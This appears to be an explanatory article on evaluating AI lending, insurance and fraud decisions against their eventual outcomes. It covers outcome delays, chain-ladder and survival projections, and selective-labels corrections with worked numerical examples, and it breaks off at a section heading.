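# Judging AI Decisions by Their Eventual Outcomes

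## Judging an AI's decisions by what happened afterwards

In outcome-based evaluation, someone records each decision as a system makes it and later compares it with what happened. For an AI that grants loans, the outcome is whether borrowers repay, and for one that settles insurance claims, it may be whether a reviewer overturns a denial. US bank supervisors call this comparison "outcomes analysis", the term used in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

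Automated systems already help decide who leaves jail before trial, which patients get an early warning, which households get housing support and who gets credit. Most of them use a model that predicts some risk. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers score such models for predictive accuracy, but nobody is accountable for the results once the system is in use. Those results can be poor. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used in hospitals to warn of life-threatening sepsis, missed 67% of patients with the condition in an external check that Liu and colleagues cite, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

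### Other ways of grading a decision

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Developers can run a system on it before release and again after every change. Some benchmarks consist of old cases with real outcomes, such as past loans. Outcome-based evaluation differs even from these because it checks decisions that the system itself made, about the people who came to it, in the organisation that uses it. Liu and colleagues point out that a general task like predicting heart disease becomes, in practice, predicting heart disease under particular protocols for tests and medication and with a particular mix of patients.

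Another approach is to grade the decision itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes human experts as the gold standard among graders, but slow and expensive. AI graders can handle far more cases, though their verdicts can vary and need regular comparison with human ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, replaces costly human judges with AI judges, which are assessed by how well they agree with human annotators. But an underwriter and an AI judge can agree that approving a loan was sensible before either knows whether the borrower will repay it.

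Reading the rationale, the reasons that an AI system states for its decision, has the same limit. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes process evaluation, which covers an agent's reasoning steps and tool use, from outcome evaluation, which covers its final solution. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. "Outcome" here means the state of a test environment when the run ends. In lending and insurance, it means what happened in the world after the decision, which can take a year to occur.

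### Prediction, decision and outcome

A hypothetical lender uses an AI to decide 10,000 loan applications each quarter. The AI approves 6,000 and predicts that 4% of those loans, or 240, will default within 12 months. For any one of these borrowers, the prediction is a probability of default, such as 4%. The decision is the lender's approval of the loan, and the outcome is whether the borrower then defaults.

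A computer can produce a prediction and a decision in the same instant, so the two are easy to confuse. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) distinguishes them using a bank loan, where a predicted chance of repayment affects nobody until a decision rule turns it into a yes or a no. If X is what the lender knows about an applicant and Y = 1 means a default, the prediction is R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), and a common rule is to approve when R(X) is below a threshold t. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) gives the example of lending to everyone with an estimated repayment probability above 80%, so t is 20%.

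The prediction does not determine the threshold t, which can come from a limited budget or from the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 100 dollars and a default costs it 900. Lending to someone with default probability p then earns 100(1 − p) − 900p dollars on average, which is positive for any p below 10%. The lender earns an average of 60 dollars from the borrower with a 4% default probability. If a default costs 3,000 dollars instead, the lender loses an average of 24 dollars on the same borrower and should refuse the loan, even though the prediction is equally good.

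Testing a prediction therefore does not test the decision rule that uses it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes evaluating a credit predictor from authorising a policy that allocates loans by its predictions. It cites work by Fuster and colleagues (2022) on machine learning in credit markets, whose results do not support the assumption that better prediction benefits every group of borrowers. Predictions can also have little effect on outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which students are likely to drop out. The study suggested that the system had little or no effect on the students' success.

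One loan cannot confirm or refute a predicted 4% chance of default, because the borrower either defaults or does not. Comparing the prediction with outcomes requires many loans.

### One loan and one claim

A label is the recorded outcome. It can differ from the ground truth, which is the actual state of affairs the label is meant to capture.

For example, a lender's AI might approve a fixed-term loan on 15 January 2025, with monthly payments due from 15 February. If the borrower first misses a payment on 15 June, the lender's payment system can show it the next day, but one missed payment is not yet a default. Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, which dates from 2000, the lender should classify the loan as substandard once it is 90 days past due, on 13 September. At 120 days, on 13 October, the loan counts as a loss, and the lender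 has until the end of that month to charge it off. (For credit cards and other open-ended credit, the limit is 180 days.) If the lender treats 120 days past due as default, it can label the loan a default only almost nine months after the AI's decision.

The lender supplies all these entries, and some depend on its own choices. If it had granted the borrower an extension in August, the account would have shown as current from that day under the Federal Reserve policy's definition.

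A borrower who keeps paying triggers no such entry, so the lender has to wait before it can call the loan good. This waiting period is called the outcome window. Here it is 12 months, and for this loan it closes on 15 January 2026. Since a missed payment takes 120 days to become a default, a borrower who first misses a payment on or after 15 October is counted as a non-defaulter. The window therefore captures only defaults that begin with a missed payment among the first eight.

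More people handle an insurance denial. The table shows what happens to a claim filed on 15 January 2025, for care the patient has already received, if everyone takes all the time available. The time limits come from *Internal appeals* and *External Review*, two pages on HealthCare.gov, the US government's health-insurance site.

| Latest date | What happens | Who records it |
| --- | --- | --- |
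| 14 February 2025 | The insurer's AI denies the claim, and the insurer explains why in writing (30 days) | Insurer |
| 13 August 2025 | The patient appeals to the insurer (180 days) | Insurer, on receiving the appeal |
| 12 October 2025 | The insurer upholds its denial (60 days) | Insurer |
| 12 February 2026 | The patient asks for an external review (4 months) | Body that receives the request |
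| 29 March 2026 | The reviewer upholds or overturns the denial (45 days) | External reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer |

The final label can arrive more than 13 months after the denial, too late for a 12-month window. If the patient gives up along the way, there is no reviewer's verdict. In Medicare Advantage, the private-plan branch of US Medicare, getting a verdict depends less on the patient's persistence. A plan that upholds its own denial must send the file to an independent reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. For a payment dispute, the patient has 65 days to appeal, the plan has 60 days to answer, and the reviewer has another 60, according to CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart*. The total is about six months.

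### What to store on the day

Comparing a decision with its outcome months later is possible only if someone stored the decision properly at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a city whose recognition system matches camera frames against a gallery. The city can reconstruct an automated action only if the record of the data's origin, the model's evaluation and the threshold all existed before the notice went out.

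Our lender's file on each decision should hold the applicant's data as they stood that day, since income and credit history may have changed by the time the outcome is known. It should also record which version of the AI system was used, so that an old version's defaults aren't counted against its successor. The file should include the predicted probability, which will later be compared with outcomes, and the action the lender took in response. It should keep the rationale in its original wording, because an explanation given after a default may be influenced by knowledge of the default.

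The file should also show whether a member of staff overrode the system. In a pilot study that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. What happened to those jobseekers was therefore mainly evidence about the caseworkers' decisions, not the tool's.

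US law requires less than this. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires creditors to keep applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after they notify the applicant. That is well beyond a 12-month window. But if a computer decides using only items that the creditor entered from a written application, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets the creditor comply by keeping those items. A lender that kept nothing else would have to run the old system again to recover the probability. Even that may fail with a generative AI model because, as Anthropic notes, outputs vary between runs.

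Two lenders could report the same default rate but deserve different degrees of trust if one stored its predictions in advance and the other reconstructed them afterwards. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) states the general proposition that systems with indistinguishable outcomes may call for different governance decisions because the evidence behind the outcomes differs. The proposition is conceptual, and the paper leaves a quantitative version to future work.

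### Counting a whole quarter

The applications that the lender decides in one quarter form a cohort, which lenders call a "vintage". A cohort matures when the outcome window closes on its last loan, so the cohort of January to March 2025 matures at the end of March 2026. Its 10,000 cases fall into four cells, according to what the lender did and what the applicant would do with a loan.

| | Would repay | Would default |
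| --- | --- | --- |
| **Approve** (6,000) | Seen: 5,760 expected | Seen: 240 expected |
| **Refuse** (4,000) | **Never seen**: good borrowers turned away | **Never seen**: losses avoided |

The lender knows that the bottom row adds up to 4,000 but has no record of how it divides. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker likewise observes outcomes only for applicants whose scores clear the threshold, which is what "selective labels" means. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes the more general point that each case reveals the outcome of only one of the possible decisions. An insurer that relies on appeals has the opposite problem from the lender, because appeals test its denials, while patients have no reason to appeal a claim paid in full.

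For the top row, the natural test is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 4%, about 4% should default, and in general P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every level of risk r. Predictions can give the correct total without being calibrated. Suppose the AI gave 3,000 of the approved borrowers a risk of 2% and the other 3,000 a risk of 6%, so that the expected number of defaults was 60 + 180 = 240. If 120 borrowers in each group then default, the total is correct but both predictions are wrong, and a prediction of 4% for every borrower would have been more accurate.

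A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes a system's authority depend on stated evidence. For example, an AI may approve loans without a human signature only while defaults in its latest matured cohort of loans stay below a stated rate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what an organisation can do with an evaluation result: deploy or block the system, raise or reduce its autonomy, escalate to human review, or roll back a change. Fixing the rule in advance matters because people with a stake in the system can usually find a reason to treat a bad quarter as an exception once they have seen the defaults.

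Judging a lending system by its outcomes is difficult for four reasons. Outcomes take time to appear, so they may reflect a version of the system that the lender has already replaced. Some outcomes are missing because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Others are recorded wrongly, such as when an extension makes a struggling borrower look current. Chance also affects repayment, so a sensible loan can default because the borrower falls ill, and a reckless one can be repaid.

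## Correcting for outcomes that arrive late

A lender that waits for a cohort to mature is judging decisions its AI made a year or more ago. If it looks sooner, it counts too few defaults, because some borrowers who will default have not yet defaulted. Under the 120-day rule, even a borrower who never makes a payment does not count as a default until about five months after approval. A three-month-old cohort therefore shows no defaults, however bad the lending was.

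Statisticians call a record censored when observation stops before the outcome appears. If a loan is six months old and up to date, the lender knows only that any default will come later. In both lending and payment fraud, good cases take longer to confirm than bad ones. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraudulent transactions are discovered quickly, while most genuine ones count as genuine only after a fixed period.

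Ignoring the delay can distort other judgements too. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a paper on Microsoft's fraud control for online purchases, uses chargebacks as its labels, meaning card payments that the bank returns to customers who dispute them. The paper warns that while some chargebacks have yet to arrive, the labels give a misleading picture of recent decisions by banks and human reviewers.

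### How growth hides worse lending

Suppose 40% of a cohort's defaults appear by month 6, 80% by month 9 and all by month 12. Lender A approves 6,000 loans every quarter, and 4% default within 12 months. Lender B increases its approvals by 50% each quarter, and 5.5% of its loans default. The table shows both lenders' last four cohorts on the same day.

| Age of cohort | A: loans | A: defaults so far | B: loans | B: defaults so far |
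| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 240 | 6,000 | 330 |
| 9 months | 6,000 | 192 | 9,000 | 396 |
| 6 months | 6,000 | 96 | 13,500 | 297 |
| 3 months | 6,000 | 0 | 20,250 | 0 |
| **All** | **24,000** | **528 (2.2%)** | **48,750** | **1,023 (2.1%)** |

B's loans are over a third more likely to default, but B has the lower average because more than 40% of its loans are too young to have defaulted.

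US bank supervisors saw a similar effect in car loans. In Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC*, an official of the OCC, which regulates national banks, said that 60-day delinquencies had risen 8.6% in a year and that rapid growth in lending had obscured delinquency and loss rates as a percentage of the total.

The simplest remedy is to compare cohorts at the same age. At nine months, A's cohort has a default rate of 3.2% and B's has 4.4%. Lenders often plot cumulative defaults against age, with one curve per cohort, so they can spot a bad cohort before it matures.

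### How long outcomes take

Card fraud is usually discovered within days. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long after the first fraud a card was blocked in a real system. Only 1% of the affected cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. When the label depends on a chargeback, the customer typically requests one nearly a month after the transaction, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020).

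For consumer loans, the Federal Reserve's 120-day and 180-day limits set a minimum delay, and the loan's terms can add to it. The OCC's *Retail Lending* handbook explains that monthly principal payments give a lender regular evidence of a borrower's ability and willingness to pay. Loans with interest-only periods, delayed first payments or a large final payment provide less of this evidence.

Insurers can take years to pay liability claims. The IRS, the US tax agency, estimated that insurers pay 25.7% of commercial vehicle liability losses from accidents in 2015 by the end of that year and 48.3% by the end of the next. They pay for damage to the vehicles themselves much faster, with corresponding shares of 89.9% and 99.4% in IRS figures from 2000. Medical malpractice claims take even longer to pay than vehicle liability claims. Friedland reports in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*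 that, by the end of 2007, US insurers had paid 1% of the estimated cost of that year's incidents under one common type of policy and 4% of the cost of the previous year's.

### Projecting a young cohort

Actuaries handle such delays with the chain-ladder method, which projects how a young cohort will develop from how older cohorts did. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) calls it the most widely used technique for estimating outstanding claims in non-life insurance. A lender can apply the method to loan defaults.

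The actuary begins with a triangle of cumulative figures, one row per cohort and one column per age. This triangle shows our hypothetical lender's defaults as of the end of September 2025. Each cohort has 6,000 approved loans, and each loan's age is measured from its own approval date.

| Cohort | By month 6 | By month 9 | By month 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2024 | 94 | 190 | 236 |
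| July–September 2024 | 98 | 194 | 244 |
| October–December 2024 | 96 | 192 | ? |
| January–March 2025 | 132 | ? | ? |

The next step is to calculate how much defaults grow from one age to the next. In the three cohorts old enough to show it, defaults rose from 288 at month 6 to 576 at month 9, a development factor of 2. In the two oldest cohorts they rose from 384 at month 9 to 480 at month 12, a factor of 1.25. In general, if C(i, j) is the cumulative count for cohort i at age j, the factor is

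f(j) = Σ C(i, j+1) / Σ C(i, j),

where both sums cover the cohorts with figures at both ages.

Multiplying the factors gives 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so 1/2.5, or 40%, of defaults normally appear by month 6. The newest cohort has 132 defaults at that age, or 2.2% of its loans. Its projected total is 132 × 2.5 = 330, or 5.5%, compared with the AI's prediction of 240, or 4%.

Actuaries usually add a "tail factor" for outcomes that emerge after the last observed age. The lender doesn't need one, because its 12-month window excludes later defaults. It still has to choose how many old cohorts to average. Friedland explains that a longer history makes the factors more stable but slower to respond to recent changes.

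The projection also magnifies chance variation. A count of 132 has a standard error of about 11, so its 95% range is roughly 110 to 154. Dividing by 40% gives 274 to 386 defaults, or about 4.6% to 6.4%. This range covers only counting error. It treats the 40% as exact and leaves out shocks that hit many borrowers at once, such as a recession.

Richman and Wüthrich rearrange the calculation to project each cohort directly to its final total. In our example, the October–December cohort has a projected total of 192 × 1.25 = 240. The three older cohorts then have final totals of 236, 244 and 240, which sum to 720. Dividing 720 by the 288 defaults these cohorts had at month 6 gives 2.5 again. Lorenz and Schmidt had proved that the two methods always agree, but thought the direct one irrelevant in practice. Richman and Wüthrich disagree because the direct method suits machine learning on individual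 claims. A model that forecasts one period at a time has to use its own earlier forecasts as inputs. A model trained only on records of 0 or 1 may handle a forecast of 0.46 badly, and direct projection avoids this problem.

### Using loans that are still open

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, offers another way to treat censored records. Its standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. It asks, at each age, what fraction of the loans still under observation default, and then multiplies the fractions that survive:

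S(t) = Π (1 − d/n),

where d is the number of defaults at each age up to t and n is the number of loans that have reached that age without defaulting. A young loan contributes to the calculation until its record stops.

The lender would normally use the exact date of every default, but grouping defaults into intervals keeps the arithmetic short. Up to month 6, 420 of 24,000 loans default, or 1.75%. From month 6 to month 9, 288 of the 17,712 loans still at risk default, or 1.63%. From month 9 to month 12, 96 of 11,616 default, or 0.83%. The estimated share of loans that reach month 12 without defaulting is 0.9825 × 0.9837 × 0.9917 = 95.85%, so the estimated 12-month default rate is 4.15%. Dividing all 804 defaults by all 24,000 loans would have given only 3.35%.

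The method assumes that loans with short records face the same later risks as loans followed for longer. That is doubtful here, since the newest cohort started worse than the others. Even if the lender analyses that cohort separately, it has to use older loans' default rates for the later months. Those rates add about 95 defaults in months 6 to 9 and 48 in months 9 to 12 to the 132 already seen, for a total of about 275, or 4.6%.

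The chain ladder projected 330 from the same records. It assumes that a cohort with 37.5% more early defaults than usual will also have 37.5% more later ones. The survival calculation assumes that the remaining borrowers are no riskier than usual. If the AI has begun to approve weaker applicants in general, 330 is the better estimate. If a batch of fraudulent applicants took loans and never made a payment, the excess defaults may be over by month 6, and 275 is more plausible. The lender would need to look at the defaulted loans to find out which happened.

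If a borrower repays a loan in full in month 5, the lender already knows that it will not default, so the loan should stay in the calculation as a good loan until the window closes.

### Estimating whether and when together

Online advertisers face the same problem with shorter delays. Someone may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later, so a recent click without a purchase can't yet be counted as a failure. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) handles purchases made up to a month after the click by training two models together. One estimates whether a person will ever buy, and the other estimates how long the purchase will take.

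In lending terms, let p(x) be the probability that a borrower with features x defaults within the window, and let G(e | x) be the share of such defaults that appear by age e. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) gives the corresponding formula for advertising, in which the probability of seeing an outcome by age e is p(x) × G(e | x). A loan can be up to date at age e for two reasons: the borrower will never default, or will default later. Its contribution to the likelihood is therefore

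(1 − p(x)) + p(x)(1 − G(e | x)) = 1 − p(x)G(e | x).

A loan that defaulted at age d instead contributes p(x)g(d | x), where g is the probability density of the delay. Training chooses the two models that together make the whole set of records most probable. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that advertisers can discard the delay model after training because they need only p(x).

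In the month-6 example, if p = 5.5% and G = 40% for every borrower, a loan that is still up to date has a probability of 0.055 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.055 × 0.4), or about 3.4%, of defaulting before month 12. That gives 198 further defaults among the 5,868 open loans, for a total of 330 including the 132 already seen. The advantage over the chain ladder is that p and G can vary from borrower to borrower.

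Chapelle assumed an exponential delay, in which outcomes arrive fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. That would fit loans badly, because under the 120-day rule no default can appear for about five months. The 2018 nonparametric model doesn't assume any particular shape for the delay distribution.

Other successors focus on systems that retrain continuously. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe a company's choice between training on fresh data with less reliable labels and waiting for reliable labels while the data goes stale. One solution is to record every click as a failure immediately, add a second copy marked as a success if a purchase follows, and adjust the examples' weights to compensate. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) reports later objections that inaccurate weights hurt performance and that the extra copies change the training data.

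None of these models can estimate the timing from recent cases alone. An eventual default rate of 5.5% with 40% of defaults visible by month 6 gives an observed rate of 2.2%, and so does an eventual rate of 4% with 55% visible. Telling the two apart requires some cases that the lender has followed for longer, and the timing in those cases must still apply to recent ones.

### When the timing changes

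Suppose defaults now come sooner, with 55% appearing by month 6. The same 132 defaults then project to 132 / 0.55 = 240, which is the 4% the AI predicted. That figure lies outside the earlier range of 4.6% to 6.4% because the range assumed the old timing. Counting more loans would narrow the range without correcting that assumption, making the lender more confident in the wrong answer.

Defaults can come earlier or later even if the same number of borrowers default. The lender might stop granting extensions, so that struggling borrowers reach 120 days past due sooner. It might also sell more loans with delayed first payments, which would postpone defaults and make the projection too low. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that projections from early fraud reports become unreliable when reporting speeds up or slows down. The early reports may also be unrepresentative,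 because some frauds are easier to detect than others.

A change in the mix of cases can have the same effect. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, contrasts card theft, which the victim may notice and report, with the use of an invented identity that builds up a good credit record for months before the fraudster spends heavily and disappears. The second kind of fraud has no victim to complain during the build-up, and the label arrives only when the lender writes off the debt. If such frauds became more common, a projection from early chargebacks would miss them. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, point out that delays in advertising also differ between advertisers and can change over time.

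The US tax tables show how much such a change can matter. For commercial vehicle liability, the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2007) estimated that insurers pay 28.8% of losses from 2006 accidents in the first year. The *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2008) put the share at 23.7% for 2007 accidents. An insurer that had paid $10 million by the end of the first year would project total losses of $34.7 million from the older figure and $42.2 million from the newer one. The official patterns are also slow to reflect changes, since the IRS initially based its 2022 patterns on insurers' annual statements for 2020.

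The lender can test the timing with a second observation date. If the old pattern still holds, the cohort should have about 264 defaults by month 9, and multiplying by 1.25 should again give 330. Suppose instead that the cohort will eventually have 240 defaults and that 90% of them have appeared by month 9. The count will then be 216, and the old factor will give a projection of only 270. A drop in the projection from 330 to 270 in three months would be a strong sign that the old factors no longer fit.

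Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The old pattern implies about 132 new defaults between the two dates, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 154, while the faster one implies 84 (66 to 102). But a count of 216 would not prove that the final rate will be 4%, because a rate of 4.5% with a smaller change in timing could produce the same two counts. The lender would have to wait until month 12 to be sure.

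Friedland shows why it helps to look at more than one kind of record. In a worked example, a car insurer says it has started to settle injury claims faster. One check is to divide payments by total reported claims, which are the payments plus the insurer's own estimates of what it still owes on open claims. At 12 months, this ratio was 18.1% for accidents in both 2003 and 2007. But the share of reported claims that the insurer had closed by the same age rose from 13% for 2003 to 28% for 2007. Managers had also said they were raising the estimates for open claims, which could keep the first ratio from rising despite faster payments. Friedland cautions that the type of claim may have changed as well.

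Actuaries often adjust their factors by hand for such events. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) lists court backlogs and changes in the mix of business among the things the method's mathematics does not express. It proposes writing the actuary's adjustments into the model as explicit terms. This also helps when a lender has a stake in its AI's results, because others can see what the lender changed.

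### The delay before a corrected model goes live

Once the lender has found a problem, it still needs time to fix the system. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied this second delay at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. The bank typically waits 10 days for a label (the labelling delay) and another 28 days to check and release a new model (the deployment delay). A new model's training data are therefore at least 38 days old when it is released.

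The researchers used 1,093,587 of the bank's transactions, spanning 5.6 years. They followed the bank's instructions to build a model that accepts or refuses transactions, but had no access to the model in actual use. They then compared fixed retraining schedules with drift detectors, which trigger retraining when the incoming data or the model's errors seem to have changed.

They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best strategy scored 0.5909 when they ignored the delays and 0.5871 when they included them. The difference is small on this scale, but it amounts to roughly 1,100 transactions, since 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000. The paper also reports that ignoring the delays overstates by up to 39.86% how well the detectors limit the decline in performance. That percentage applies to the benefit of retraining,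 not to the model's overall score.

The delays also changed which strategy was best. A different detector led once they were added, and it did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. When the researchers used the same two delays on a set of electricity prices, no retraining schedule beat leaving the original model alone, apparently because each new model was already out of date by the time it was ready.

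Simonetto and colleagues also ran tests on 1,124,606 records from Lending Club, an online lender, but applied the bank's 10-day labelling delay to them. Loan defaults take months, so that part of the study is weak evidence of how retraining would work for a lender that learns from repayment.

For our lender, the labelling delay matters far more than the deployment delay. Suppose its AI began to approve bad loans in January 2025. If the lender waits for the first affected cohort to mature at the end of March 2026, the AI will have decided another 40,000 applications by then, and it will decide about 3,000 more during a 28-day release process. Acting at month 6 would cut the 40,000 to 20,000, but at that point the lender can't tell a default rate of 5.5% from a rate of 4% with borrowers defaulting sooner. If it waits for the month-9 count, the AI will decide another 10,000 applications first.

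## Outcomes that are never observed

However long our lender waits, it will never observe outcomes for the 4,000 applicants it refuses each quarter, because they have no loan to default on. An insurer misses some outcomes for both denied and paid claims, because some patients never appeal a denial and a false claim rarely comes to light once it has been paid.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that person. Medical statisticians have long known a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they are already worried about.

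Let D = 1 mean that the lender approves an application and Y = 1 that the applicant would default on a loan. A model trained on past loans estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among approved applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this is a different quantity from P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among all applicants.

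### How refusing good borrowers improves the default rate

Suppose a more cautious lender receives the same 10,000 applications and approves only the 3,000 that look safest. If 60 of these borrowers default, its default rate is 2%, half our lender's. Our lender approves the same 3,000 people and 3,000 more, and 180 of the extra borrowers default, a rate of 6%. If a repaid loan earns 100 dollars and a default loses 900, lending is profitable when fewer than 10% of borrowers default, so the extra loans are profitable. The cautious lender turns away 2,820 people who would have repaid and earns 240,000 dollars, while our lender earns 360,000.

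The lender could not find the mistake in its records, because they contain 60 defaults and 7,000 applicants with no outcome. A gate based only on the default rate would favor the more cautious AI, and a developer could pass it by lowering the threshold t. The lender should at least report its approval rate next to its default rate. Even then, a falling approval rate could mean either that the AI has become too strict or that the applicants have become riskier.

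### What the records allow

The default rate if the lender had approved everyone is

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0).

Our lender knows everything here except the last factor, the default rate among the people it refused. If none of them would have defaulted, the total is 240 out of 10,000, or 2.4%. If all of them would have, it is 4,240, or 42.4%. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of applicants refused, so a lender with a thousand times as many applications would face the same gap if it refused the same share.

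Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst reports the whole range that the data allow and narrows it only with assumptions that others can inspect. If the refused applicants were on average no safer than the approved ones, their default rate was at least 4%, which raises the bottom of the range to 4%. If they were also at most ten times as likely to default, the top falls to 18.4%, and a reader who doubts the factor of ten can recalculate with another number.

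A lender can still make some decisions when the bounds are wide. Suppose 100 of the 500 approved borrowers with a particular kind of loan defaulted, and such loans lose money at a 20% default rate. The lender can stop making them without knowing anything about the people it refused. But it can't use the same records to justify lending to a kind of applicant it has always turned away. Observed outcomes are therefore much better evidence for tightening a lending policy than for loosening it.

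Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to fairness. They compare an algorithm with every other rule that could use the same inputs, measuring accuracy for each of two groups and the fairness gap between the groups. An algorithm is on the "frontier" if no alternative does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Missing labels complicate the comparison because the same unknown outcomes affect the scores of both the algorithm and its alternatives.

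The paper's result applies when accuracy means the share of wrong decisions and fairness means similar approval rates. If no possible pattern of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every such pattern. This could matter in court, since US employment discrimination cases can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications to real data are still in preparation, so it is unclear how often real records would contain enough information to rule an algorithm out.

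### Filling in the missing labels

In credit analysis, reject inference means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. In a simple version, the lender trains a model on its approved loans, applies it to the refused applicants and adds the estimates to its data. Suppose human underwriters made the quarter's decisions and refused 4,000 people, and the model estimates their average default risk at 11.5%. The lender adds 460 presumed defaults to the 240 real ones, for an overall default rate of 7%.

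This assumes that a refused applicant is as likely to default as an approved one with the same recorded features. An analyst who doubts that can multiply the refused applicants' risks by, say, 1.5, which raises the overall rate to 9.3%. But the records can't show whether 1.5 is right. Retraining on the estimates can't show this either, although it makes the evidence look stronger by increasing labelled cases from 6,000 to 10,000.

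De-Arteaga and colleagues propose relying on human experts where they agree. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that the experts would make the decision that reveals a case's outcome, the researchers assume the experts were right and fill in the label the experts expected. A lender using this method would record an applicant as a defaulter if practically every underwriter would have refused the loan.

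The researchers tried this on records from the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County in the US, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities placed a child outside the home within 730 days, and the data included it only for calls that staff had chosen to investigate. Filling in labels did not change the model's overall performance, probably because staff had dismissed few calls with near-certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that confident dismissals were common and always correct. A model trained only on investigated calls did poorly on the altered data, but this was visible only when the evaluation included the filled-in cases.

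The altered data show that the method can help if the experts are right, but don't show that the experts are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception. If every underwriter refuses applicants from one district, the method will label them all as defaulters.

Hospital data often contain the opposite assumption. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) describe datasets that count patients without a test result as healthy. A group that doctors test too rarely then looks healthier than it is, and a model trained on the data may recommend even fewer tests for that group. They propose training a model on the tested patients, using it to estimate each untested patient's probability of illness, then retraining on everyone and repeating until the estimates settle. The training also accounts for how likely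 each patient was to be tested. In simulations and a partly simulated sepsis task, this method reduced the bias between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The method still requires the recorded features to be sufficient for predicting illness, and it provides no information about patients who had no chance of being tested.

### Weighting the approved cases

Another remedy uses only real outcomes but counts some of them more heavily. Inverse-probability weighting gives each approved loan a weight of 1/P(D = 1 | X), so that it also stands for similar applicants whom the lender refused. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants have a steady salary and half have an irregular income:

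| Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Weight | Estimated defaults if all were approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 with a salary | 4,500 (90%) | 45 | 1.11 | 50 |
| 5,000 with an irregular income | 1,500 (30%) | 195 | 3.33 | 650 |
| **All 10,000** | **6,000** | **240** | | **700 (7%)** |

The answer is the same 7% that reject inference gave. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because both methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same features are equally risky, which statisticians call "missing at random". The assumption fails if underwriters noticed something they did not record, such as an applicant's evasive answers about a previous debt. If the refused applicants with irregular incomes would have defaulted at 23% instead of 13%, the overall rate would be 10.5%.

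Weighting also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval, a condition called overlap or positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released defendants to represent the detained ones. Very small chances of approval are also a problem. If the lender approves one in 100 applicants of some kind, each of those loans has a weight of 100, and a single default adds 100 defaults to the estimated total.

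When both conditions hold, Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate their frontier exactly instead of bounding it. Their estimator uses machine learning to model each person's chance of having a recorded outcome, which helps when there are many features. But a better model of the recorded features cannot account for information the underwriters didn't record.

### When hidden information reverses the ranking

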